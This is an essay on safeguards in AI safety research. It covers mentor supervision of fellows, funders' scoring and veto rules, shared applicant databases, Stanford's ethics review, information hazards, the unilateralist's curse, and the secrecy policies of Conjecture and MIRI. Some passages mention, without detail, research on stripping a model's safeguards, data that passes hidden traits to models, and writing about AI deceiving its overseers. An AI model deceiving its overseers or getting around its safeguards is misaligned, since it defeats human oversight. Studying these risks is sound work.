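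In *Mentoring and Research Misconduct*, Wright, Titus and Cornelison (2008) examined the US Office of Research Integrity's files on trainees found to have committed misconduct, to see what each mentor had done. The study covered 45 trainees, 33 of them postdoctoral researchers, in cases closed between 1990 and 2004, according to *Scientists Who Cheated Had Mentors Who Failed to Supervise Them* (Brainard, 2008). Almost three quarters of the mentors had not reviewed the trainee's source data, and two thirds had not set standards for research. Over half of the trainees described some kind of stress, though the files contained no convincing evidence that mentors had caused it.

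The study had no comparison group of honest trainees, which matters a great deal. Let *u* be the share of honest trainees whose mentors also did not review their data. The odds of unreviewed data among the misconduct cases, relative to the odds among honest trainees, are then

(0.75 / 0.25) ÷ (*u* / (1 − *u*)).

Nobody knows whether *u* is closer to 50% or 75%. If it is 50%, the ratio is 3, which would suggest that reviewing data helps, although careful mentors may differ in other ways too. If it is 75%, the ratio is 1, and the finding gives no evidence that reviewing data helps.

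Some files may also contain no record of a mentor reviewing the data simply because nobody asked about it. The Office of Research Integrity's *ORI Newsletter* (2008) reports that only 18 of 49 university committees had begun to ask about the mentor's role.

In one case from the newsletter, a trainee's co-authors had the chance to review six versions of a manuscript, but none of them noticed the problems in the raw recordings, though some had far more experience with the technique than the trainee. Reading drafts is evidently a poor substitute for checking data, so in AI safety a mentor could read a sample of the model's outputs before accepting a fellow's claim that the model behaves safely.

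This evidence is most relevant to false assurances, which can result from invented or careless data. It is less relevant to hazardous findings, where the research may be honest and the harm comes from sharing it.

Courses in research ethics are not clearly a good substitute for mentorship. In the survey by Anderson and colleagues, early-career researchers with ethics training were more likely to report problematic handling of data, perhaps because training made them better at recognising it. Among mid-career researchers, a combination of separate and integrated training was associated with lower odds of problematic behaviour in three categories. Teams led by Antes and by Watts have carried out meta-analyses of integrity training, but *A Taxonomy for Research Integrity Training* describes the evidence that such training works as nominal and often impossible to compare, because courses have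 different aims and evaluators measure different things.

*Testing an active intervention to deter researchers' use of questionable research practices* reports an experiment that found no support for its main hypothesis. The intervention even seemed to lead some researchers to rationalise such practices, and the paper suggests changing research environments instead of individuals. *Research Integrity Among PhD Students at the Faculty of Medicine*, which compares three Scandinavian universities, raises the possibility that strong role models undo the effect of good courses, and recommends training supervisors as well. An AI safety programme may therefore achieve more by spending an hour preparing mentors to discuss misuse than by lecturing fellows for an hour, though nobody has compared the two.

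### Too little senior time

All of these safeguards need experienced people with time to spare. In winter 2023–24, 95% of mentors said an additional fellow would take time from their own projects, and 20% said it would take time from their other fellows. Some fellows already had little supervision. One who worked remotely met their mentor for only 20 to 30 minutes a week near the end, and another had a mentor who knew the project only in outline.

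Checking more thoroughly would make the shortage worse. Frederick Grinnell, a cell biologist quoted by Brainard, thought routine spot checks of data would be expensive and unnecessary. He talked regularly with the five people in his laboratory, so anyone who invented data would have to keep adding to the lie. That seems reasonable for a group of five, but it is harder for a mentor who supervises fellows on top of a full-time job.

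MATS has responded by recruiting more mentors and research managers. It had 63 fellows and 23 mentors in winter 2023–24, or nearly three fellows per mentor, and planned to have 1.2 fellows per mentor in summer 2026. New mentors may be less experienced, so the ratio may overstate the improvement. Research managers save mentors some time, but they can't always judge the research. In winter 2023–24, 40% of mentors with a research manager said the manager could use more research experience, and MATS planned to look for this when hiring.

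### Mentors who are wrong

A mentor can prevent harm only if the fellow takes their advice, but a fellow who always does so will also repeat the mentor's mistakes. To address this concern, MATS advised fellows in 2023 to "download but don't defer", meaning they should understand their mentor's views without simply adopting them. It invited speakers who disagreed with each other, mixed fellows from different research groups in housing and discussions, and let several fellows change mentors. The written plan was also meant to make fellows think through their own assumptions.

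These are sensible measures, but MATS has not reported how often fellows challenge a mentor or whether they are right when they do. Fellows who want an extension also need their mentor's endorsement, which makes disagreement risky. Encouraging fellows to own their projects also reduces a mentor's power to stop a dangerous one. It may be best to give fellows wide freedom over ideas and much less over steps they can't reverse, such as releasing code or model weights.

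Sometimes the mentor and fellow make the same mistake. They may have chosen each other because they share an approach, and neither may think to ask whether it could speed up capabilities research. A mentor's employer can add to the problem. In the discussion about fellows' commitment, MATS rejected the idea that safety researchers at leading AI companies care little about the effects of their work. The critic agreed that they care, but doubted that they could fairly assess whether working there does good, since their jobs depend on believing that it isn't harmful. The doubt is fair, because researchers who sincerely care can still have a conflict of interest.

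Writing about research misconduct in 2008, Ned Feder and Walter Stewart, former scientists at the National Institutes of Health, argued that junior researchers can see some senior scientists profiting from cautious dishonesty, and that no amount of tutoring or stricter supervision would fix this. Their claim is too strong for AI safety, where there is no comparable evidence of dishonest mentors, but fellows still learn from what mentors do as well as from what they advise.

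MATS also screens mentors. For winter 2024–25, it used advisers' ratings to choose mentors and decide how many fellows each could take. For returning mentors, it also used ratings from research managers and former fellows. This screening could catch a neglectful mentor, and advisers with varied views might notice when a mentor is mistaken, but they would probably miss a mistake that most of the field shares. A second reader from a different research area, or from outside the mentor's company, would be more likely to catch that kind of mistake.

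### After the programme

Supervision usually ends with the programme. MATS surveyed or interviewed 18 of 36 former fellows about five months after the 2024 extension. A third were doing independent research, and 17% were unemployed. One person had taken a non-safety technical job at a leading AI company.

The shortage of senior researchers makes this worse. According to the 2025 interviews, organisations without time to train juniors hire people who need little supervision. Juniors who need the most supervision are therefore the least likely to get a job that provides it, and some of them continue alone.

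MATS considered offering alumni more career coaching, help with backup plans and peer support groups. Many alumni value the programme's online workspace, where they discuss safety research and hear about jobs. They could ask for advice there, but nobody is responsible for checking their work. A programme could name someone for alumni to consult before they release risky findings. This would take little staff time if such findings are rare.

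## Checks by funders before money is granted

A researcher who leaves a programme to work alone usually needs a grant, so a funder may be the last to review a project before it starts. The funder can judge a specific plan, which an admissions team often doesn't have, and can ask for changes before paying.

### How the AI Risk Mitigation Fund decides

The AI Risk Mitigation Fund supports people and projects that aim to reduce the dangers of AI. According to the fund's *Our grantmaking process*, one manager takes charge of each application, weighs its benefits, drawbacks and cost, and scores it from −5 to +5. Other managers can then read the application and the first assessment and add their own scores. The fund approves the grant if the average passes a threshold, probably between 2.5 and 3. Outside reviewers then check matters such as charity law, and almost all approved applications pass.

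The fund says it tries to screen out grants with "a sufficiently high probability of large downside risks". It is particularly concerned about work that may contribute to "significantly faster AI progress". It also worries about "safety-washing", which means making a dangerous AI system look safe. The fund does not say how likely a harm must be for it to reject a project, or how managers should score such a risk.

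### Averages and vetoes

An average can hide one strongly negative opinion. Suppose five managers score two projects, and the threshold is 2.5.

| Project | Invented scores | Average | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 5, 4, 4, −4 | 2.8 | Fund |
| B | 3, 3, 2, 2, 2 | 2.4 | Decline |

The fund would pay for project A, which one manager thinks would do serious harm, and decline project B, which all five think would do some good. It would pay for a project even if one manager scored it −5, as long as the other four scores averaged more than about 4.4.

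Whether funding project A is a mistake depends on why the fifth manager objects. If that manager is just more pessimistic than the others, averaging is a good way to stop one person's temperament from deciding the outcome. But the manager may be the only one who has noticed that the method would help companies train more powerful models. Lone objections of this kind are probably common. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026), a study of ethics concerns at AI conferences, found that these concerns often came from one reviewer rather than the whole panel.

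The scale adds to the problem because it stops at −5, so a manager who thinks a grant could do a hundred times as much harm as the best grant does good can't score it any lower. With five managers, changing one score from +5 to −5 lowers the average by only 2 points.

A fund could let strong objections block a grant regardless of the average. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 2% of projects would be harmful, and that each manager independently objects strongly to 40% of harmful projects and 5% of good ones. The last column is in multiples of a good project's value.

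| Rule for five managers | Harmful projects stopped | Good projects stopped | Harm needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| One strong objection blocks | 92% | 23% | 12 |
| Two strong objections block | 66% | 2% | 1.7 |

Letting one manager block a grant is better than requiring two managers to block it only if a harmful project does more than about 38 times as much harm as a good project does good. With ten managers, a single-veto rule would stop 40% of good projects.

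A less drastic option is to let one strong objection trigger a closer look. The objector would write down the reasons, and a specialist would check them before the fund decided. In the example, about a quarter of applications would get a second review, but no good project would fail solely because of one person's mistake.

These figures depend on managers judging independently, which is unlikely when they read a colleague's assessment first. A commenter on *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai*, which announced a funding round with public reviews, suggested collecting reviewers' first impressions privately and then seeing how discussion changed them. A fund could use this method only for judgments of harm, by asking each manager to name the worst plausible outcome before reading a colleague's assessment.

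### Projects that other funders declined

A funder may receive a project that several others have already rejected. This creates adverse selection, in which the projects still looking for money are worse on average than all the projects proposed. The new funder often can't tell whether others rejected a project, or why.

*Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (Linch, 2023) describes cases seen mostly at the Long-Term Future Fund, which made many small AI safety grants. In one case, the fund managers could not tell how a proposal differed from ordinary capabilities research, although several people in the community had endorsed it. In another, a different funder reported serious doubts about a project leader's competence in a sensitive field. Other applicants had produced nothing with earlier grants, or there were concerns about their integrity. Many of the rejected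 projects later found money elsewhere. Some donors said they had paid for a project because they were confident the fund would support it, when the fund had already turned it down.

Funders have reasons to keep such judgments private. They may have promised confidentiality, and public criticism could hurt an applicant and discourage others from applying. The fund's managers also did not want people to treat their subjective opinions as fact.

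Most rejections, however, are for reasons other than harm. Linch says the main one is that a project's likely benefits don't seem to justify its cost, so a rejection is weak evidence of danger. Suppose that 5% of projects are harmful and that each funder independently declines 80% of harmful projects and 50% of good ones. The chance that a project is harmful rises to about 8% after one rejection and about 18% after three. A new funder who refused every project that three others had declined would turn away a good one more than four times out of five.

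Having more funders helps good and harmful projects alike. With one funder, 50% of the good projects in this example get money, and so do 20% of the harmful ones. With five independent funders, the figures rise to 97% and 67%, because a project needs only one of them to accept it. (The same problem arises when any one of many people can release hazardous information.)

Linch also describes a case where caution would have been a mistake. While Linch was investigating some minor warning signs about an applicant, another funder made the grant, apparently without the same checks. Linch later followed up and was reasonably sure that none of the worries had come true.

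### Rare successes and harmful failures

Austin, replying to Linch on behalf of the funding platform Manifund, doubted that adverse selection was worth much effort to prevent. Austin compared early grants to investments in startups, where an investor can accept 99 failures to avoid missing one enormous success. Jeff Kaufman, another commenter, objected that a bad grant can also do harm, for example by paying for outreach that turns people against AI safety.

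Austin answered with two hypothetical sets of 100 projects. The first has one project worth +1,000 and four worth −100, and the second has two worth +1,000 and three worth −1,000. The rest are worth about zero. Austin thought a funder should accept almost everything in the first case, but that careful filtering would matter a lot in the second.

We can test this by adding two kinds of check, with invented error rates. A light check stops 60% of harmful projects and 10% of the big successes. A strict check, which passes only the ten most impressive applications, stops 90% of harmful projects but also 70% of the big successes.

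| Set of projects | No check | Light check | Strict check |
|---|---|---|---|
| One big success, four moderate harms | +600 | +740 | +260 |
| Two big successes, three equally large harms | −1,000 | +600 | +300 |

Austin is right that strict selection can do worse than no selection, but the light check gives the best result in both cases. In the first case, it is worthwhile as long as it wrongly stops fewer than 24% of the big successes. The argument for accepting many failures is therefore much stronger against demanding impressive applications than against looking for specific signs of harm.

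Austin believes that the best projects do much more good than the worst do harm, and that the best ones often look unpromising at first. The evidence is Austin's own project, Manifold, which several funders turned down. One success story can't show how common such cases are, and nobody has measured how large the worst harms are compared with the best successes.

Austin supported consulting other funders about large grants, such as those over $50,000. For smaller grants, consulting might not be worth the delay and interruption, and Manifund had consulted others about only 2 of its first 20 or so grants. But a grant's size is a poor guide to the harm it could do, since a researcher may need very little money to find and publish a way around a model's safeguards. The research topic would be a better basis for deciding whether to consult other funders.

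### What gatekeepers tell each other

By 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund and one team at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had been sharing information about applicants fairly regularly for about a year, though data protection made this difficult for most applications. Linch was working on a wider arrangement and proposed some rules for it. Funders would share outside experts' opinions and what they had learned about an applicant's character, but not anything told in confidence or the mere fact that a proposal had fallen below their threshold. If a source had not agreed to have the details shared, the funder would share only its own judgment.

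That last rule is risky for applicants. A second funder would hear that an applicant has an integrity problem without seeing the evidence, and the applicant might never learn of the accusation. A commenter on Linch's post argued that funders should publicise serious, proven misconduct such as faked data, and otherwise let each funder judge for itself. This would limit rumours, but a witness may agree to speak only if nothing becomes public, and under this proposal other funders would never hear the warning.

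Training programmes are starting to share information too. Kairos (2026) is piloting Talent Commons, a database about job applicants and programme participants, with several organisations that recruit people into AI safety. The database is one part of two years of work by Kairos, which Coefficient Giving is funding with $50 million. Kairos hopes that employers and programmes will routinely use the database to find people, and it may add a single application form for several research programmes. SPAR, a large research training programme that Kairos runs, received 6,000 applications in its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier.

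Kairos describes the database mainly as a way to find promising people, but programmes could also use it to decide whom to avoid. Suppose everyone applies to the same five programmes, each using a filter that stops 60% of harmful applicants and 10% of good ones.

| Arrangement | Harmful people shut out of all five | Good people shut out of all five |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent decisions | 8% | 0.001% |
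| One shared decision | 60% | 10% |

When funders decide separately, most harmful applicants get a grant from at least one of them, but the funders almost never all reject a good applicant. Deciding together makes screening much more effective, but it also makes each mistake much more serious.

Talent Commons has some protection against this. Candidates must consent, and they can see everything in their profiles, add to it, or leave. A candidate is much better off being able to see a false claim than being the subject of a rumour, though Kairos's announcement does not describe a way to appeal against false claims. Referees may also share their doubts privately instead of putting them in a record that the candidate can read. And if nearly everyone has a profile, an employer may be suspicious of someone who has left.

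*Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* proposes a way to pass on ethics concerns about a rejected paper without treating them as settled. The next reviewers may otherwise never hear of them. The study recommends that authors confidentially disclose the concerns when they resubmit, and say whether they changed the research or dispute the criticism. An independent ethics reviewer could then assess the concerns without telling the other reviewers where they came from. Funders could ask applicants for the same disclosure. This would give honest applicants a chance to reply, but dishonest ones could leave a concern out, so funders would still need to check some answers with each other.

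### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

The best evidence on checks before funding comes from Stanford University. *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) describes the first year of a review that researchers had to complete before an AI institute released their grants. The review covers harm to society, including misuse of the results by others, whereas ordinary university ethics boards protect the people who take part in a study.

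Applicants write a statement of at least a page on their project's risks and what they will do about them. Early applicants tended to argue that harms were unlikely, so the organisers began requiring specific countermeasures. After the institute has chosen the proposals it wants to fund, at least two academics from different fields read each one and rate their concern from 1 to 5. The whole panel then discusses the most worrying cases. The panel can approve a project, ask for changes or, as a last resort, recommend against funding, but the institute makes the final decision.

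The panel reviewed 41 proposals and asked for a further response on 16 of them (all 6 large grants and 10 of the 35 small ones). It eventually supported every project. For 26 of the small grants, it raised risks that the researchers had not mentioned.

Of the 35 researchers who led small projects, 23 answered a survey, and all said they would submit to the review again, though some only if they had to. 58% of respondents said it had influenced the design of their research. The interviews suggest a smaller effect so far. Only 4 of the 16 people interviewed could name a concrete change, although 6 others were at an early stage and expected the review to influence their work. One of the four had made privacy the main research question. Another researcher could not act on the panel's advice because the team had already collected its data, which is a good reason to hold such reviews early.

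Some of the changes were modest. One team was developing a way to detect stress at work, which employers or governments could use for surveillance. The panel approved the project after the team agreed to explain in every paper why its privacy protections matter. Such a promise might influence other researchers, but it would not stop an employer from leaving the protections out.

Bernstein and colleagues point out that they did not know what researchers thought about ethics beforehand, and that some had applied because of the review. They also designed the process they were evaluating. Their study is good evidence that a funder can require such a review without driving researchers away, but it offers no direct evidence that the review prevented harm, because nobody compared the projects with similar ones that weren't reviewed.

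Stanford HAI (2024), the AI institute that funds the projects, reported that the review had covered more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million. Deliberate misuse was a concern in 61% of the institute's projects. In one, researchers planned a tool to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic, and realised that someone could use it to design poisons. They offered to monitor its use, but the panel wanted stronger measures. The researchers consulted officials and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate, and returned to the panel for more help. The panel's organisers then began developing a framework for handling misuse of AI in biomedicine.

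The 2024 report gives no count of refusals or measure of harm prevented. The effect of these checks also depends on whether researchers keep their promises after they receive the money. Stanford planned to look at this in annual grant reports. A much larger European scheme rarely arranged later checks on individual fellowships, at least at first. *Ethics appraisal procedure in 79,670 Marie Skłodowska-Curie proposals* found that in 2014 reviewers asked for an ethics check during the project for only 21 of the 1,305 fellowships on the main list for funding.

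### Published criteria for harm

Some rejected applicants complain that AI safety funders have no formal criteria. One advocacy group received rejection letters with no scores or explanation of how the funders had weighed its strengths and weaknesses. Critics want written scoring guides like those of many traditional foundations, with staff free to override the total score if they explain why. In reply, a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund said the fund deliberately chose managers with different principles, so it had no universal criteria. Another grantmaker feared applicants would learn to meet the criteria without doing useful work.

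The complaint is too strong as a general claim. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Assessment Criteria* include the risk that a project might contribute to more dangerous systems, and whether the applicant manages that risk well. In its *Request for Proposals* for AI governance projects, which closed in January 2026, Coefficient Giving asked whether applicants had identified "significant potential failure modes and downside risks". It assessed this mainly in the second stage, after a short first form. That order saves time and does no harm if the later review is thorough, since nobody receives money based on the first form alone.

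But Coefficient Giving's criterion mainly tests whether applicants understand the risks and can prioritise them. An applicant could describe a serious danger well and still propose a project that should not go ahead. The funder assesses applications "holistically", so it may well reject such a project, but applicants can't tell how much risk it will accept. Its earlier call for technical research, Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025), offered about $40 million. The main announcement set out no general test for harm, though a separate guide gave requirements for each research area.

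A scoring guide would not solve this by itself. If risk counted for 10 points out of 100, a dangerous project could lose all 10 and still outscore safer ones, just as a project with one very low score can pass on its average. Funders would do better to make the risk of serious harm a separate test that every project must pass, whatever its other merits.

The Long-Term Future Fund closed in 2026 because its managers wanted to do other work. It had made more than 820 grants worth almost $35 million since 2017. Its outgoing lead also mentions in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that unusual grants created legal and reputational risks for the charity that housed the fund. Over time, these risks limited what the lead was willing to consider. A check that protects the funder from such risks can turn away good projects without making the world safer.

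Some of the managers planned to continue at the AI Risk Mitigation Fund and at Lightcone Commons, a new platform that expects to distribute $15 million to $25 million in its first round. Evaluators there rank projects, and each funder decides which evaluators to follow. A last-place ranking doesn't show whether a project is useless or dangerous. The Long-Term Future Fund passed most of its applications to the platform, but only with the applicants' consent.

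In August 2026, EA Funds, which had run the old fund, opened the Transformative AI Fund with a new team and about $1 million. Its grants are typically between $10,000 and $150,000, and it aims to be fast and "tolerant of failure". It expects most grants to achieve little and a few to succeed spectacularly, which is close to Austin's view. The launch announcement includes no criterion for harmful projects. The fund has promised quarterly reports on what it supports and why, and the team could use them to explain how it decides that a project is too dangerous to fund.

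## Norms on sharing hazardous information

A funder can refuse to pay for a dangerous project but has much less control over what researchers share once work begins. A fellow can mention a result at lunch, post it online or hand over the code. Whether they do depends largely on norms, meaning shared expectations about what to keep quiet and whom to ask first. These norms can fail by letting hazardous findings out or by holding back useful ones.

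### Kinds of information hazard

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011), the standard account of the problem, defines an information hazard as a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. A false claim that a model is safe can also do great damage, but it falls outside this definition.

Several of Bostrom's categories apply to AI safety. A data hazard is specific information that is dangerous, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An idea hazard is a general idea that is dangerous even without the details, because a capable person can work them out. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to a dangerous possibility that is already public. A development hazard arises when progress in a field gives people new powers that lead to harm, even if they have no particular enemy in mind.

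Ideas that speed up AI are usually idea hazards and development hazards. A safety researcher who studies how a model works may accidentally discover a cheaper way to train one, and an engineer at an AI company may need only a sentence or two of description to use it. Methods of misuse are closer to data hazards when they come with working code, but the idea alone can be enough to enable misuse, as it may have been with the MATS project on how models refuse harmful requests.

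A newer worry is that published text may shape the models trained on it. Language models learn from online writing, so an essay on how an AI system might deceive its overseers could become training material for such a system. The closest of Bostrom's categories is the template hazard, in which people copy a bad role model, although a story about a treacherous AI is fiction and so isn't strictly an information hazard. The owl experiment by Anthropic's fellows suggests that someone who reads a text to check for hazards may not recognise everything a model could learn from it. However, a model generated the number sequences in that experiment, so the result is not direct evidence about essays or stories.

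Bostrom points out that secrecy can itself create an attention hazard, because an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable. He also thinks the best response to an information hazard is often to do nothing, because the benefits of sharing knowledge so often outweigh the harms.

### The unilateralist's curse

A hazardous finding may get out even if everyone in a field is careful and well-meaning, because it takes only one person to release it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) called this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Each person who could act independently estimates whether acting would do good, and some estimates are too high. The person with the highest estimate is the one who acts, so a group acts too often even if its members' estimates are right on average.

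One example is the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each had decided to keep it secret. Staff at the *Progressive* magazine then pieced together the mechanism and published it because they believed nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War.

If *N* people know of a harmful finding, and each independently has a chance *p* of wrongly deciding to release it, the chance that at least one of them does so is

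1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If each person who knows of a hazardous finding independently has a 1% chance of releasing it, the chance that someone does is 10% with 10 people, 63% with 100 and over 99% with 500. The size of the whole field therefore matters less than the number of people who know of the finding. At the same 1%, a fellow who presented a hazardous result to a MATS round of 120 people would create a 70% chance that someone releases it.

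In a model by Bostrom and colleagues, the chance that a person mistakes a harmful action for a good one depends on how harmful it is. If the harm is as large as the typical error in people's estimates, each person has about a 16% chance of thinking the action is good. With four people, the chance that at least one acts is about 50%. Findings that would obviously do terrible harm are less likely to be shared, since few people would misjudge them so badly.

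Broad recruitment worsens the unilateralist's curse by adding people who might hear of a hazard or discover it themselves. Newcomers may also make more mistakes. If 100 people each had an independent 1% chance of wrongly releasing a finding, the chance that at least one would release it would be 63%. If half of them had a 3% chance instead, it would be 87%. Training and selection can reduce the error rate, but limiting who knows reduces the risk more. Halving the original 1% chance for everyone would lower the overall risk from 63% to 39%, while telling only 10 people would lower it to 10%.

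These figures depend on people making mistakes independently. Researchers who took the same courses and read the same forums probably share many opinions. That would make a release less likely than the formula implies if most of them are right, but it would not help if most of them are wrong.

The same arithmetic applies in reverse if anyone can block a release. Suppose a finding is harmless and useful, and each of 100 people independently has a 1% chance of wrongly objecting to it. If one objection is enough to stop publication, there is a 63% chance that the finding won't be published.

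### Consulting, voting and deferring

The first remedy Bostrom and colleagues consider is discussion. People who share their evidence may come to agree, or at least discover that one of them has noticed a danger the others missed. But discussion takes time, and people often still disagree after hearing the same facts. Consulting people about whether to release information also spreads it to them. If each adviser has a 1% chance of wrongly releasing a finding, asking five adds a risk of about 5%.

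People can also correct for the unilateralist's curse without talking to anyone. Before releasing a finding, someone can suppose that everyone else who knows about it has decided to keep quiet. They would then be the most optimistic of the group and would probably have overestimated the finding's value. They should therefore require a larger estimated benefit as the group grows. In one version of the model, where the errors in people's estimates vary as much as the true values do, a person acting alone should release anything with an estimated benefit above zero. With two people, each should release only if the estimated benefit is at least about half the size of a typical error, and with four, only if it is at least about as large as a typical error. Few people could make this calculation in practice, since they would need to know how many others have the same information.

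The last remedy is to let the group decide, even if some members disagree. Members might follow an existing institution's rules, hold a majority vote, or imagine how a vote would go and act accordingly. Even letting an arbitrary member decide, such as the tallest, would remove the bias towards acting, though it would leave the decision to one person's judgment. The following table compares some rules for an invented group of five, in which each person independently has a 20% chance of misjudging any finding.

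| Rule | Harmful findings released | Harmless findings blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may release | 67% | 0.03% |
| One chosen person decides | 20% | 20% |
| Majority vote | 6% | 6% |
| Four of five must agree to release | 0.7% | 26% |
| Anyone may veto | 0.03% | 67% |

Majority voting leads to far fewer mistakes overall, but researchers who fear catastrophe might prefer to require four votes to release a finding. The better choice depends on how common harmful findings are. If 1 finding in 50 is harmful, requiring four votes is better only if releasing a harmful finding does more than about 196 times as much damage as blocking a harmless one.

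In 1974, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines that most of the field accepted.

Someone also has to decide who can vote. People who thought a line of research was too dangerous may never have learned the skills to pursue it, so a vote among those who could release a finding would leave out some of the research's strongest critics. A vote among the researchers on an AI safety project would have the same flaw.

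*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that acting alone has usually benefited the world. Bostrom and colleagues themselves concede that history does not clearly support their principle of conformity. Much of what people now regard as progress came from dissidents whose contemporaries would have voted against them. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote among the officials who had access to them.

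Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful rebels may simply be easier to remember than unsuccessful ones. They also suggest that past scholars were too deferential for other reasons, so the unilateralist's curse may have pushed them closer to the right amount of independence. Scientists now win prizes for being first, which may make the curse more dangerous than before.

The model also fits Ellsberg's case poorly because it assumes that everyone involved wants what is best for the world. Officials may have stayed silent to protect their careers, and employees of an AI company who know that its product is unsafe may do the same. A norm of deferring before publishing a way to strip an AI model's safeguards shouldn't also discourage researchers from reporting a danger that their employer wants to hide.

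### Conjecture's three classes of project

Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) is an unusually detailed attempt to turn these ideas into rules. Conjecture is an AI safety startup whose chief executive, Connor Leahy, had co-founded EleutherAI, a research collective that builds language models in the open and releases them for anyone to use. This openness lets researchers outside the big companies study models they could not afford to train, but nobody can recall a model after its release. Conjecture wanted more control over information, and said that the need for a coordinated organisation was a major reason it was founded.

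The policy covers employees, interns and collaborators. It puts every project into one of three classes:

- **Secret.** Only people named on a written list may know about the project.
- **Private.** Members of named groups may know, for example everyone at Conjecture and at one other safety organisation.
- **Public.** Anyone may know, though staff should still use discretion.

Each secret or private project has an access document that lists who knows about it and which details they may discuss more freely. A coordinator, at first Leahy, has access to all of them. Conjecture explained its caution by citing the unilateralist's curse. If each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all of them do so is 74%. If each has a 95% chance, it falls to 21%.

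When a project begins, its leader and the coordinator discuss what it covers, who already knows about it, and which class it should be in. Anyone may ask to start a project as secret, and the coordinator must justify a refusal. New technical work that could conceivably advance capabilities should start as secret. A member who wants to add someone to the list first asks the project leader, then gives the other members a chance to object. The coordinator settles any dispute and can veto an addition.

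Conjecture makes it harder to open up a project than to restrict it. Every member and the coordinator must agree before a secret project becomes private. Before a private project becomes public, every member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders must agree. Conjecture was considering well-known alignment researchers as the outsiders. Making a project less open requires only the coordinator's agreement and usually the project leader's, but Conjecture warns that hiding something already public may attract attention to it.

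The rules on openness recreate the problem of too many vetoes. If a project is harmless and each member has a 10% chance of wrongly opposing its release, three members would all agree 73% of the time, but ten would do so only 35% of the time. When Conjecture posted the policy on a forum, one commenter objected to decisions by consensus and warned that consulting outsiders could take months instead of days. The commenter suggested deadlines for the coordinator, such as answering the same day about sharing a private project with someone and within two days about adding a collaborator to a secret one. The commenter also thought a second person should know all the secrets, because a chief executive with nobody to discuss them with would find it hard to make good decisions.

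Conjecture's secrecy policy is to fire anyone who leaks deliberately, including senior leaders, but to treat honest mistakes leniently so that people will report them quickly. According to the policy, stressed or isolated people are more likely to leak. It also suggests not giving anyone only secret work. Staff who meet someone at an event whose idea relates to a secret project must follow the normal process for sharing information, even if they may never have another chance to talk.

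The policy applies only to information that could advance AI capabilities. A way to remove a model's safeguards would therefore fall outside it unless it also helped someone build better models. A training programme that copied these rules would need to extend them to information that enables misuse, since its fellows may be at least as likely to find a new attack as a faster way to train a network.

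### MIRI's default of non-disclosure

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that was one of the first organisations to work on AI alignment, adopted a simpler rule. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) announced that it would keep most of its results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific safety benefit.

One of MIRI's reasons was that it could not predict where its work on basic concepts for understanding advanced AI would lead. These concepts might resemble interval arithmetic, which keeps track of rounding errors in calculations but doesn't make computers faster, or probability theory, which people developed long before it became central to machine learning. MIRI thought it should publish widely in the first case but was much less sure about the second.

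It also reported that worry about capabilities was making its researchers reluctant to think about some ideas. Researchers said they thought more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would leave the room. The new rule let them discuss an idea with colleagues first and assess its dangers only before sharing it more widely. This argument is about productivity as much as safety, and it runs against the usual assumption that secrecy slows research, but it depends on researchers' own impressions.

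MIRI acknowledged that the rule had a real drawback, since it would make it harder to work with outsiders on the same problems. It thought the loss to everyone else would be small, because early and confused ideas are of little use to most people and take a long time to explain.

Two years later, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reported that the non-public research that had most excited its director, Nate Soares, had "largely failed". The project had looked for new ways to build AI that could be made safe, without relying on the standard methods of training neural networks. Soares was unsure whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory.

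This outcome does not settle whether secrecy was a mistake, because ambitious research often fails even when it is done openly. However, outside critics might have spotted a flaw in the theory sooner, and other researchers can learn less from a failure when they have seen only an outline of the work. Secrecy also looks less beneficial in hindsight, since an approach that did not work was probably less useful to companies building AI.

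MIRI has since changed course, saying in January 2024 that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. It described candid communication as a good default and planned to expand its research team partly to explain its results better. During the 2025 fundraiser, a MIRI employee gave a personal view that a research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced "(essentially) nothing". The same employee praised MIRI's earlier work on the theory of agents because many of its ideas had become basic to how the field discusses the subject. The ideas could have that influence only because people outside MIRI had heard about them, and MIRI had published much of the work.

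### How far individuals should defer

Most newcomers don't work under a policy like Conjecture's, so they must decide for themselves how much weight to give other people's fears. Some alignment researchers have proposed that people should not share anything another researcher considers hazardous, even if they think the fear is mistaken. They argue that researchers have very different theories of how AI could go wrong, and nobody knows whose is right. If everyone shares whatever looks harmless according to their own theory, someone will eventually leak something dangerous according to the correct one. Or researchers will learn to confide only in people who already agree with them, and the field will split into groups that can't correct each other.

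The proposal exempted things a person already knew or later worked out alone. Without this exemption, a stranger could forbid all talk of birds by declaring them dangerous. Critics also objected that if Alice told a colleague about her research and Bob, who had nothing to do with it, thought it hazardous, the colleague would have to keep quiet about it. In a field of thousands, someone will object to almost anything, and one objection would be enough to stop colleagues from discussing the research.

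The proposal's author accepted that the wording was unclear and said that only the person who shared the information should have this power. In the revised version, a person who learns something from someone who considers it hazardous should stay silent about it until they would have learned it anyway.

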